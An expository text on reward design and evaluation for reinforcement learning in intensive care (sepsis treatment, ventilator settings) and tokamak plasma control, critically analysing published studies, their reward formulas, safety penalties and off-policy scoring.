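Records can also make vasopressors look deadly, because doctors give the most to the sickest patients, who die most often. A trial avoids this error. Comparing patients in the same state reduces it, but 750 states can't capture everything a doctor sees. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid losses that no electronic record contains. Because of such gaps, the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with fluid. The system also ignores earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

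### The argument over blood pressure

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that the reward left out the short-term correction of low blood pressure, which is why doctors give fluids and vasopressors. Without a reward for this, they wrote, the agent could not learn how the doses relate to blood pressure.

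They built their own version from the published description, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In the one patient whose course they showed, blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of hours 20 to 35, yet their agent recommended no treatment.

They also criticised the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can plummet, a doctor can start vasopressors, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may then show a patient with normal pressure on vasopressors, and the agent may learn to give the drugs to people who don't need them.

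In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that they chose 90-day survival because it is what matters to patients. Randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets. Other evidence suggested that improving short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen could worsen long-term survival. They added that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that making the numbers look good may not be the best treatment.

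They rejected the reconstruction as evidence about their own system because it used a different model and a small part of the data, and left out patients for whom the hard decision was whether to start a drug. They also thought the single patient was an odd example, because the real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, probably for a reason outside the data. They accepted that four-hour time steps were coarse, and described the system as a proof of concept that was far from ready for use.

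Survival is a better standard than blood pressure for judging a treatment, but a poor reward signal for learning individual doses. An engineer could use both, keeping survival as the goal and adding blood pressure through the safe form of reward shaping. Other researchers have changed the goal itself. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, built a reward from the main factors in mortality and indicators in treatment guidelines. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) compared three rewards for treating low blood pressure.

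### Scoring a policy nobody has tried

The other dispute was about the evidence that the agent would do better than doctors. In the second set of records, the researchers estimated an average return of 84.5 for the agent and 56.9 for the doctors. If the rewards are +100 and −100 and we ignore discounting, a policy with average return v has a death rate of (100 − v) / 200. That gives death rates of about 8% for the agent and 22% for the doctors, which would be a surprisingly large improvement from adjusting two treatments.

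The researchers obtained these scores by *importance sampling*. They weighted each recorded patient by how well the doctors' treatment matched the agent's policy, and averaged the returns with those weights. A patient's weight is the product of one ratio for each step:

(probability that the agent chooses the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors choose it)

For this purpose they let the agent take its preferred action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. Other things being equal, a single disagreement between the doctor and the agent cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. The score therefore depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done.

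Jeter and colleagues objected that deaths among very sick patients count fully against the doctors, but hardly at all against an agent that would have treated those patients differently. They pointed to a strange result in the original paper, where a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the researchers' 500 models.

Komorowski and colleagues answered that the method scores a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest patients. They said their agent did not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their answer explains the strange result but also confirms that the method can give a high score to a policy that would be disastrous for sick patients, so the agent's own high score is weak evidence that it would save lives.

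News reports said little about such doubts. The university's own news item, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that researchers had found the technology could predict the best treatment strategy.

Doctors can learn more by looking at individual patients. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) compares what happened to a patient with what a model predicts under a learned policy. One patient was recovering without complications, and the doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. The learned policy recommended restarting them at larger doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in the lungs. The review also found that real blood pressure rose soon after a dose of vasopressor, while the simulated pressure hardly moved. The model may have misrepresented how the drug works, and no change to the reward could fix this mismatch.

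Researchers still use the same task to test new algorithms. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) keeps the 25 actions and the goal of survival. One of its measures is how often the policy agrees with the doctors. A policy that copied the doctors would score perfectly on this measure, even though the research aims to improve on what they do.

### Four hazards and a 30-point penalty

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, re-examined the AI Clinician using a method from safety engineering that starts from the harm a system could do and works back to software requirements. The team included members of the original group and safety engineers from the University of York. The agent controls two treatments and can give too much or too little of each, so they looked for four hazards, one for each possible error. They drew on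 medical literature and expert opinion, and expert clinicians refined the scenarios over several rounds.

The table lists the rules and how often doctors broke them in 984,269 data points from the Boston records. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation. Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy but the closest one in the data.

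| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition arose | Times doctors took the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose, over 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg or less and central venous pressure of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
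| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 mmHg or more, central venous pressure of 15 mmHg or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The original agent made fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors in A, B and D, but the difference in C was not statistically significant. The test treated the decisions as independent, but many came from the same patient a short time apart, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported significance suggests.

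The team then retrained the agent, keeping the reward for survival but subtracting 30 points from the return for every unsafe decision. They found this number by trial and error, as the amount necessary and sufficient to change the policy.

Doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, or 2.2% of all data points. (The four counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more, perhaps because some decisions fall under two scenarios or because one of the figures is wrong.) The original agent would have made 20,079 unsafe decisions and the retrained one 18,929, or 1.9%. Festor and colleagues describe the retrained agent's total as a 12% reduction from the doctors' total. Compared with the original agent, the reduction is just under 6%.

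The penalty reduced the number of unsafe decisions by less than a tenth compared with the original agent. One possible reason is that survival outweighed the penalty. Another is that the agent could not tell exactly when a rule applied. If it still distinguished patients only by which of 750 groups they belonged to, some groups would include blood pressures both above and below 55 mmHg, and the agent would have to choose one action for the whole group.

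The count also shows only that the agent responded to the penalty, because the team penalised certain decisions and then counted those same decisions. They took the patients' conditions from the records, but those conditions would have been different if the agent had been in charge of treatment. They also did not examine whether patients did worse after the decisions they had labelled unsafe.

### When doctors break the written rule

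In scenario A, doctors took the "unsafe" action more than half the time. These decisions make up about 70% of doctors' unsafe decisions, so the overall comparison depends heavily on the rule that defines "unsafe" in this scenario. Either doctors often neglect patients with dangerously low blood pressure, or the rule leaves out something doctors know.

Festor and colleagues looked for patterns by training a model to predict unsafe decisions from the patient's condition. In scenario A, doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had less organ failure, was not sedated and had low lactate (high lactate is a warning sign in sepsis). The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the patients may also have been dying. Like the original study, the team excluded patients whose treatment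 had been withdrawn, but they acknowledge that some end-of-life patients will have remained in the data.

In Scenario B, by contrast, doctors rarely broke the rule, and when they did, the patient tended to be very ill. Such patients may have needed a high dose at first, and doctors may then have kept them on it too long by mistake. But doctors may also raise blood pressure on purpose for good reasons, such as to treat spasms in the brain's arteries after bleeding around the brain.

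The retrained agent recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct untreated low pressure. This is an improvement if the rule is right. But if the doctors were right, the penalty taught the agent to recommend a powerful drug for people who didn't need it, while still reducing the number of decisions counted as unsafe.

Intensive care doctors who had not treated the patients could help separate mistakes from justified decisions by reviewing the charts for a sample of the 15,630 cases. Recurring good reasons, such as a recovering patient or a decision not to prolong life, could become exceptions to the rule. An expert who states a rule from memory may leave out exceptions that she makes every week. But frequent exceptions don't prove that practice is sound, because the team also lists time pressure and a lack of resources among the likely causes.

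### Two scores on different scales

Festor and colleagues estimated the average return of the original policy at 99.5, that of the retrained policy at 90 and that of the doctors at 0. It would be easy to read the first two numbers as the cost of safety, but they come from different reward functions. The original score counts survival only:

original score = survival points of the original agent

retrained score = survival points of the retrained agent − 30 × its unsafe decisions per patient

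Even if both agents kept the same number of patients alive, the second score would be lower because it includes penalties for unsafe decisions. One unsafe decision for about every three patients would account for the full 9.5-point gap. Survival might also have risen or fallen, with the penalties making up the rest of the difference.

Festor and colleagues say they expected the penalties to lower the score, but conclude that they improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The two scores neither support nor contradict this conclusion. To test it, the team would have to score both policies on survival alone and report the unsafe decisions separately.

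The scores are implausible as measures of survival. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, a score of 99.5 would mean that one in 400 patients died, and a score of 0 would mean that half did. In the original Boston records, about 19% of patients died within 90 days.

### Whether to forbid or to penalise

Festor and colleagues call their rules safety constraints, but the agent can break them and take a penalty. Survival scores +100 and death −100, a difference of 200, so a penalty of 30 is equivalent to a drop of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival (30 / 200). The agent will therefore give a forbidden dose if it estimates that the dose raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but not if it estimates 10.

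In that case, the agent breaks the rule because it estimates that an unusual dose would save one more patient in five. A doctor would surely use the dose if that were true, but offline learning tends to overestimate the value of actions that are scarce in the records. The penalty works as a margin for error, but nobody based its size on how large those errors were.

Firm medical exclusions therefore belong among the constraints. If a dose is never acceptable for a certain patient, the engineer can remove it from the list of actions, so the agent can't choose it even if its estimates are wrong. A doctor can check such a rule by reading it, but she can't tell from a 30-point penalty how often the agent will break the rule. The original AI Clinician excluded rare treatments in this way.

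Here a penalty above 200 points would work almost like a constraint, because one decision can gain at most 200 points from survival. The agent might still break a rule once to avoid breaking it twice later.

Engineers have good reason to use penalties when a rule is uncertain. A constraint treats pressures of 54 and 56 mmHg as entirely different, although the difference is not clinically important, while a penalty could grow gradually as the pressure falls. Penalties also handle conflicts between rules better. Festor and colleagues suggest a further hazard, rapid fluid infusions in patients with heart failure. If an engineer wrote this as a ban on all fluid for these patients, one with low pressure and low central venous pressure would fall under one rule that requires fluid and another that forbids it. The agent would have no permitted action if both rules were constraints, but it could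 choose the lesser harm if they were penalties.

Penalties can also cover harm that the survival reward misses, such as a stroke the patient survives. But they may count some harm twice, because the agent already loses its survival reward when untreated low blood pressure kills the patient.

How often doctors break their own rule gives some indication of how firm it is. They followed rule B in 97.5% of cases, so it could become a constraint once someone adds the exception for brain injuries. Making rule A a constraint would force the agent to contradict the doctors in more than half of the cases the rule covers, so it should remain a mild penalty or a warning until someone has reviewed the charts.

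Because the system only advises, constraining it is less drastic than constraining the doctor, who can still order a dose the system is barred from recommending. But this safeguard depends on doctors thinking for themselves. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which doctors either form their own opinion, so the advice saves them little effort, or follow the advice blindly.

### Whether other doctors recognise unsafe advice

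Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard in a mock ward. They asked 38 intensive care doctors to examine a mannequin with realistic monitors and charts and prescribe fluids and vasopressors. After prescribing, the doctors saw advice that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice.

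Following the 2022 work, the team defined unsafe advice as an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. In one scenario, the advice was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. Specialists who did not take part in the experiment tried out the scenarios beforehand and confirmed that they were credible. The team called them an independent panel of intensivists, but they worked in Imperial College's own critical care research group. The team also recruited participants through the local hospital trust, so doctors elsewhere might define unsafe advice differently.

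The participants said they would stop the unsafe advice in 83% of cases and the safe advice in 29%. They said they would either stop the unsafe advice or ask for a senior colleague's opinion in 92% of cases. The researchers note that they chose extreme doses, which may have made the danger easier to spot than it would be in practice. Even so, in about one unsafe case in twelve, the doctor neither stopped the advice nor asked for help.

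The doctors' prescriptions varied widely, even though they all had the same information about each patient. This suggests that an engineer who consults a panel of experts may find more agreement on which extreme doses to exclude than on the best dose.

The study also mentions that the agent's task differs from ordinary practice. Intensive care doctors don't usually prescribe hourly doses. They set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and a nurse adjusts the doses to reach it. The doctors' experience is in choosing targets, which the AI Clinician doesn't have.

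### When to start vasopressin

When to add a second vasopressor is a narrower decision and easier to check. Doctors usually begin with norepinephrine and may later add vasopressin. The OVISS study (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), published in *JAMA* in 2025, used reinforcement learning to choose the timing. According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned strategy typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, while doctors waited until 0.37. Guidelines recommend starting at about 0.25 to 0.50.

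*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors who read such studies, urges caution because the apparent reduction in deaths was larger than earlier research suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so the drugs may have no effect on survival, though some weaker studies suggest that it matters which patients receive them and when.

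A single threshold for starting vasopressin is simple enough to test in an ordinary trial, unlike a policy with 750 states and 25 actions. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min and at 0.4, and the researchers compare deaths within 28 days. Doctors can depart from the recommendation for individual patients. The trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether an agent that chooses when to start for each patient would do better than a fixed threshold.

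## Ventilator settings and the several objectives written for one task

Many patients with sepsis also need a ventilator, and researchers have trained agents to choose its settings too. But four papers published between 2023 and 2026 use four different reward functions for much the same task, and the same treatment can score well under one and badly under another.

### What a ventilator controls

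A ventilator pushes oxygen-enriched air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Staff set the tidal volume (the size of each breath, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight), the number of breaths a minute, and the percentage of oxygen in the gas (FiO₂). They also set PEEP, the pressure left in the lungs after each breath out, which can keep the small air sacs open. Driving pressure is the pressure added on top of PEEP to push a breath in.

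Ventilator settings that are too weak can leave the patient short of oxygen or let carbon dioxide build up, which makes the blood acidic. Settings that are too strong can overstretch and inflame the lungs, which is called ventilator-induced lung injury. Too much oxygen is also harmful, and a long time on the ventilator raises the risk of infection and weakens the diaphragm.

Larger breaths and more oxygen quickly raise the blood's oxygen saturation, the percentage of its haemoglobin that carries oxygen. They are also among the settings that do harm, but some very sick patients need them, so an engineer can't simply ban them.

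### Four reward functions

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepVent, an agent that chooses settings every four hours for up to 72 hours. Its reward is

last step: +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −1 if not

every other step: (Aₜ₊₁ − Aₜ) / (A_max − A_min)

Here Aₜ is the patient's score at step t on a shortened version of APACHE II, a scale that intensive care units use to rate how ill someone is. A higher score means a sicker patient, so the formula as printed rewards the agent when patients get worse. The paper says the reward should encourage improvement, so the two scores are probably printed in the wrong order.

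The team removed FiO₂ and breathing rate from the scale, because an agent could otherwise earn points for choosing a "normal" setting when the patient needed a higher one. Nine items remain, including temperature, blood pressure and sodium, but none measures oxygen in the blood.

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, left survival out of the reward. They wanted policies that doctors could read, so they trained some of their agents as decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about the patient. The reward for each four-hour step is

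r = gain in saturation − 0.375 × [tidal volume ≥ 10 mL/kg] − 0.75 × [FiO₂ ≥ 60%]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The gain counts only if saturation is below 95% both before and after the step, because very high saturation can be harmful.

That rule leaves a loophole. If saturation rises from 85 to 94, the agent earns 9 points. If saturation then rises to 96 and drops back to 85, the agent loses nothing and can earn the 9 points again. The paper reports no such behaviour, but the formula allows it, much as the boat race allowed circling.

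IntelliLung, a European project, rewards its agent every hour. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, give the formula as

r = (weighted share of seven measurements in their safe ranges) − 1 + w × VFD / 28

VFD stands for ventilator-free days, roughly the number of days in the first 28 (30 in some studies) that the patient spends alive and off the ventilator. The −1 is a time penalty, so that the agent can't gain by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator to collect points for good measurements.

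In Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the agent uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to take the patient's recent history into account. Its last step earns +1 or −1 for 90-day survival, as in DeepVent. Every other step earns

r = 0.5 × (Aₜ − Aₜ₊₁) / A_max + 0.5 × (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) / D_max

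where A is the APACHE II score and D is the driving pressure. Yu and colleagues added driving pressure because survival does not reveal early lung damage, which can cause long-term problems even in patients who live.

This formula rewards changes, so a rise and a later fall of the same size cancel out. Suppose driving pressure rises from 14 to 25, stays there for three days and returns to 14. Ignoring discounting, the driving-pressure rewards add up to zero, even though the lungs spent three days under high pressure. A penalty for each hour at high pressure would count that exposure.

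### Who chose the terms and the weights

| Agent | Clinicians' reported part in the reward | Where the weights came from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVent, by Kondrup and colleagues | None, though the reward borrows a standard medical score | No reason given for the scale of the two parts |
| Readable policies, by Lee and colleagues | None; the paper cites medical studies for its thresholds | A computer search over five values for each penalty |
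| IntelliLung, by Yousuf and colleagues | Helped to define the aims, the measurements and their safe ranges | Not explained, and the value of w is missing |
| Transformer agent, by Yu and colleagues | None; expert guidance informed the safety tests | 0.5 each, with no reason given |

DeepVent's designers saw independence from specialists as an advantage. They criticised earlier rewards for needing a lot of domain knowledge and hoped theirs would work in many areas of medicine.

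Lee and colleagues searched for penalties that balanced gains in saturation against aggressive settings. At a penalty of 0.75, four hours of high oxygen are worthwhile if they raise saturation by one percentage point, but not if they raise it by half a point. A doctor could have judged that trade-off. The penalty for high tidal volume is half the penalty for high oxygen. The computer search produced that ratio, and the paper gives no medical argument for it.

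### What the IntelliLung clinicians decided

IntelliLung has 15 medical and technical partners. Two of the paper's six authors work in anaesthesia and intensive care at the university hospital in Dresden. Clinicians took part from the start, when the team was deciding which patients to include and what the agent should achieve.

Together they set a main aim of shortening the time on the ventilator and a second aim of keeping oxygen levels and vital signs within safe limits. They preferred ventilator-free days to survival alone because survival depends heavily on the patient's underlying disease. Getting survivors off the machine sooner also helps them, even if no more patients survive.

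Experienced physicians then helped choose the seven measurements and their safe ranges. Clinicians also helped select the patient information the agent receives, and they divided each ventilator setting into ranges that make sense in practice. They helped set the rule that a gap of at least six hours in the records separates one period of ventilation from the next.

The ranges for the six settings can be combined in 26,880 ways, but only 1,870 of these occur in the records. One version of the agent could choose only from those 1,870. This excludes combinations that doctors avoid, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen. But it also keeps any bad choices that doctors made, and the team plans to look for these with clinicians.

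The definition of ventilator-free days also involves a value judgement. Some researchers give zero to anyone who dies within the period. Yousuf and colleagues count the days between leaving the ventilator and death, so a patient who dies after leaving the ventilator scores higher than one who dies on it. A patient who comes off on day 8 and dies on day 20 has 12 ventilator-free days, the same as a patient who stays on for 16 days and survives. Yousuf and colleagues do not say whether clinicians approved this.

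The paper also does not say how many clinicians took part or who chose the weights. Three of the seven measurements are closely related measures of blood oxygen, yet together they carry half the total weight. The safe range for heart rate starts at 70, so a calm patient with a heart rate of 65 loses points. A second group of doctors might question both choices.

A less visible problem is that the hourly bonus for ventilator-free days could encourage long stays. The team first gave the bonus once, at the end, but the results depended heavily on w. They then gave it every hour, and argued that this would not encourage long stays because the bonus shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches 28 days.

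However, the total also depends on how many hours the agent collects the bonus. If all seven measurements stay in range, the agent earns 1 point an hour for them, which cancels the time penalty and leaves only the bonus. It then earns 24 × w × 27/28, or about 23w, for one day on the ventilator and 168 × w × 21/28, or 126w, for seven days. Without discounting, the total keeps growing until day 14. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the team used for one of its agents, the total peaks at about a week.

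Measurements outside their ranges have the opposite effect, because the hourly penalty can then exceed the bonus. In the team's data, higher estimated returns were correlated with shorter ventilation (−0.33). The fault therefore mainly affects patients who are doing well, who are also the most likely to be ready to come off the ventilator.

### One patient and two rankings

An invented patient has an oxygen saturation of 89%, too much carbon dioxide and slightly acidic blood. Treatment A raises FiO₂ from 50% to 60%. Treatment B keeps FiO₂ at 50% and raises the tidal volume from 6 to 7 mL/kg, which clears more carbon dioxide. The table lists IntelliLung's ranges and weights and the patient's measurements after each treatment.

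| Measurement | Safe range | Weight | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3–7.45 | 2 | 7.28 | 7.33 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 28–55 | 2 | 58 | 50 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 55–80 | 2 | 77 | 63 |
| Saturation in a blood sample (%) | 88–96 | 2 | 93 | 90 |
| Saturation by skin sensor (%) | 88–96 | 2 | 93 | 90 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 60–109 | 1 | 75 | 75 |
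| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 70–109 | 1 | 95 | 95 |

Under Lee and colleagues' reward, A gains 4 points for saturation and loses 0.75 for high oxygen, so it scores 3.25. B gains 1 point and loses nothing, so A scores higher.

A leaves pH and carbon dioxide outside their ranges, so under IntelliLung's reward it receives 8/12 − 1 = −0.33 for each hour at these values. B has everything in range and receives 12/12 − 1 = 0. If the patient has the same number of ventilator-free days either way, B is better.

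The first formula does not include carbon dioxide, and the second scores saturations of 90% and 93% equally. The larger breaths in B would also raise the driving pressure, which Yu and colleagues penalise but neither formula includes. A doctor would choose partly by diagnosis, which is also missing from both formulas.

### When a small change in the reward changes the policy

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that studies should treat sensitivity to the reward as a main result. Healthcare aims often conflict. For example, rewarding short hospital stays can favour discharging patients too early. Weighting such aims requires judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. If small changes in the reward produce a very different policy, Zhao argues, the researchers have discovered a problem in how they specified the goal and cannot claim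 to have found the best policy. More data would not settle which reward is right, because the choice depends partly on values.

Lee and colleagues trained one of their ventilator decision trees with and without the two penalties. It chose high oxygen in 99.25% of steps without the penalties and never with them. Under the policy trained with the penalties, saturation fell by an average of 1.87 points among the few patients who ended below 95%, so the policy probably withheld oxygen from some who needed it.

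A tiny penalty might have had much the same effect as those larger ones. About 87% of the patients started with saturation above 95%. While a patient stays above that level, the saturation term is zero whatever the agent does. All settings would then score the same without a penalty, so even a penalty of 0.001 makes high oxygen always score worse.

A term can also be in the formula but have almost no influence. When Yousuf and colleagues replaced the bonus for ventilator-free days with +100 for survival and −100 for death, the correlation between the agent's estimated returns and whether measurements stayed in range fell from 0.37 to 0.04. The safe ranges were the same both times, but the larger numbers outweighed the term for staying within them.

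The discount factor has a similar effect in DeepVent. Kondrup and colleagues call long-term survival the agent's main objective, but they chose a discount factor of 0.75 after searching for the best training settings. A full 72 hours has 18 steps, so at the first decision the survival reward is multiplied by 0.75¹⁷, which leaves less than 1% of its value. The agent's early choices therefore depend mostly on short-term changes in the severity score.

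Zhao's argument is weaker when two treatments are almost equally good, because a slight change in the reward may then reverse the agent's choice with little effect on patients. Doctors would have to judge whether the resulting policies differ in ways that matter. The difference clearly matters if one policy gives high oxygen almost always and the other never does.

Zhao asks researchers to list every term in the reward, its scale and timing, and who chose it, and to vary the important weights at least once. Where people dispute a trade-off, Zhao prefers a range of policies, each better on one aim and worse on another, to a single weighted score. None of the four ventilator papers shows in its main text how small changes in its final weights would alter the treatments the agent recommends.

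*Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) describes reward design as the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data. It calls for researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs, and for the field to reward this work as a contribution in its own right. Basu and Precup also co-wrote the DeepVent paper.

### Rewards written by language models

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, use a language model for much of the design. They say that small changes in weights can greatly change a policy, citing Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. They also complain that designers usually choose weights without a systematic reason.

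Their method starts with statistics on each measurement in the records, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it is related to death. A language model picks the most important measurements and explains each choice. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the measurements that most runs selected, and ask clinicians to check the list and the explanations. They compare the repeated runs to a vote among several clinicians, but runs of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, which a panel of clinicians might catch.

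The language model then writes a set of candidate reward functions. Each one has the form

r = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) − λ × (amount of treatment)

where Φ estimates the patient's health. It is higher when measurements are close to normal and recent, and it shrinks as the stay goes on. A program tests the candidates on past records and selects one that balances three criteria: whether high returns go with survival and stable organs, with fresh measurements, and with improvement from little treatment.

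The first two terms have the form of safe reward shaping, but there is no survival reward for them to supplement, so Φ becomes the goal. Only its starting value and its discounted final value count. An agent that stabilises a patient on day 2 gets no more credit for health than one that does so on day 9, if both patients leave on day 10 in the same condition. As the stay gets longer, the discounted final value shrinks and the penalty for treatment matters more, which could lead the agent to treat too little.

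Xu and colleagues tested medR on sepsis, dialysis and ventilation. On the ventilation task, with 2,168 patients, the clinicians' policy scored −57, a policy trained only on survival scored −31, and medR's policies scored between −18 and −19. But the rewards used for scoring came from another language model, so the result shows that medR's policies do well by that model's standard, which might differ from the one doctors would use. Xu and colleagues do not report how many clinicians checked the measurements, or whether any of them checked the finished reward functions.

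### Evidence from patients

All of these teams estimated from past records how well their policies would do, and none reports testing its agent on patients. Yu and colleagues cite a survey that found the same of every reinforcement learning system for critically ill patients. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes another ventilator agent, EZ-Vent, whose developers trained it on more than 26,000 cases and also evaluated it on records.

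These estimates often show the agent beating the doctors, but the doctors were not trying to maximise the agent's reward. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what goals the doctors in the records had for each patient.

Yu and colleagues tried several policies on 98 "digital twins", computer simulations of the heart and lungs based on data from real patients. DeepVent had scored higher than the clinicians on past records (0.79 versus 0.46), but in the simulations it met all the limits on oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak pressure less often (34.7% of the time versus 43.9%). The transformer agent met them 48.0% of the time. The agents differed in their learning methods as well as their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which reward was better.

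Ventilator-free days have the strongest link to patient research because several large trials have used them as the main outcome. This supports using them to measure treatment, but it does not show that an agent trained to increase them would treat patients better. In 2025, Yousuf and colleagues were preparing a study following new patients at hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland, and they said that randomised trials would also be necessary.

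## Fusion plasma and building cooling, with goals set by the people who run the plant

The four ventilator teams rewarded different things for nearly the same task. Physicists who run a fusion experiment have less to disagree about, because they can state the electric current they want in amperes and the outline of the plasma in centimetres. The managers of a large cooling plant want to use less electricity while keeping the water cold enough, and they have instruments that measure both. Engineers have trained agents for both kinds of plant and run them on the real equipment, and they could use the experts' targets almost unchanged. The limits were harder to state, because some existed only in the staff's habits or in the design of the old controllers.

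### A timetable of targets for a plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne use their tokamak, TCV, to study how a plasma's shape affects its stability and how well it keeps its heat. For each new shape, control engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance, then design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape.

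In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single agent. The team came from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center. Ten thousand times a second, the agent reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages for 19 coils. It learned in a simulator, usually for one to three days, and the team then ran the finished policy on TCV without further adjustment.

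The physicists stated their goal as a schedule of target currents, shapes and positions for the plasma. In the first test, the agent had to take control of a plasma carrying 110,000 amperes, raise the current to 150,000, stretch the plasma vertically and shift it by 10 cm. It then had to form an X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, before returning the plasma to its earlier shape and lowering the current to 70,000 amperes. The physicists used 32 points to mark the outline they wanted at each moment.

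The team thought errors below 5,000 amperes and 2 cm were a reasonable goal. The agent's typical errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 cm. The software that works out the plasma's outline from magnetic measurements is accurate only to about 1 cm, so the team could hardly have confirmed a much better result.

### From many targets to one number

For each target, the engineers turned the error into a score between 0 and 1. A follow-up paper by Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describes a score that depends on two reference errors, "good" and "bad":

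score = 2 / (1 + 19ᵘ), where u = (error − good) / (bad − good)

An error at or below "good" scores 1, and an error equal to "bad" scores 0.1. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two ends, so these scores follow its written description.) For the outline, "good" was originally 0.5 cm and "bad" was 5 cm, which gives an error of 2 cm a score of 0.55.

The engineers combined the scores with a formula that gives most influence to the lowest one. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the scores and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, then

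combined score = (w₁x₁exp(αx₁) + w₂x₂exp(αx₂) + …) / (w₁exp(αx₁) + w₂exp(αx₂) + …)

With α = 0, this is an ordinary weighted average. As α becomes more negative, the result moves towards the lowest score. If the current scores 0.9, the outline scores 0.3 and the weights are equal, the average is 0.6, but the combined score with α = −5 is only 0.33. With an average, precise control of the current could make up for a badly misshapen plasma.

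The formula can lower the combined score when one of the individual scores improves. If the score for the current rises from 0.9 to 1 while the score for the outline stays at 0.3, the combined score falls slightly, from 0.328 to 0.321, because the higher score now has less influence. A physicist who checked only the list of targets would have no reason to expect this.

Degrave and colleagues used this formula or a geometric mean, depending on the experiment. They scaled the result so that one second of perfect control earned 100 points.

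### The limits that ended a run

When the agent broke an operating limit in the simulator, the run ended and the agent received a large negative reward. Degrave and colleagues mention limits on the current in each coil and on the edge safety factor. This factor describes how the magnetic field lines twist near the plasma's edge, and a value that is too low indicates a risk of instability. Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also lists runs that ended because the plasma had moved too far from its target or because the simulator could not solve its equations.

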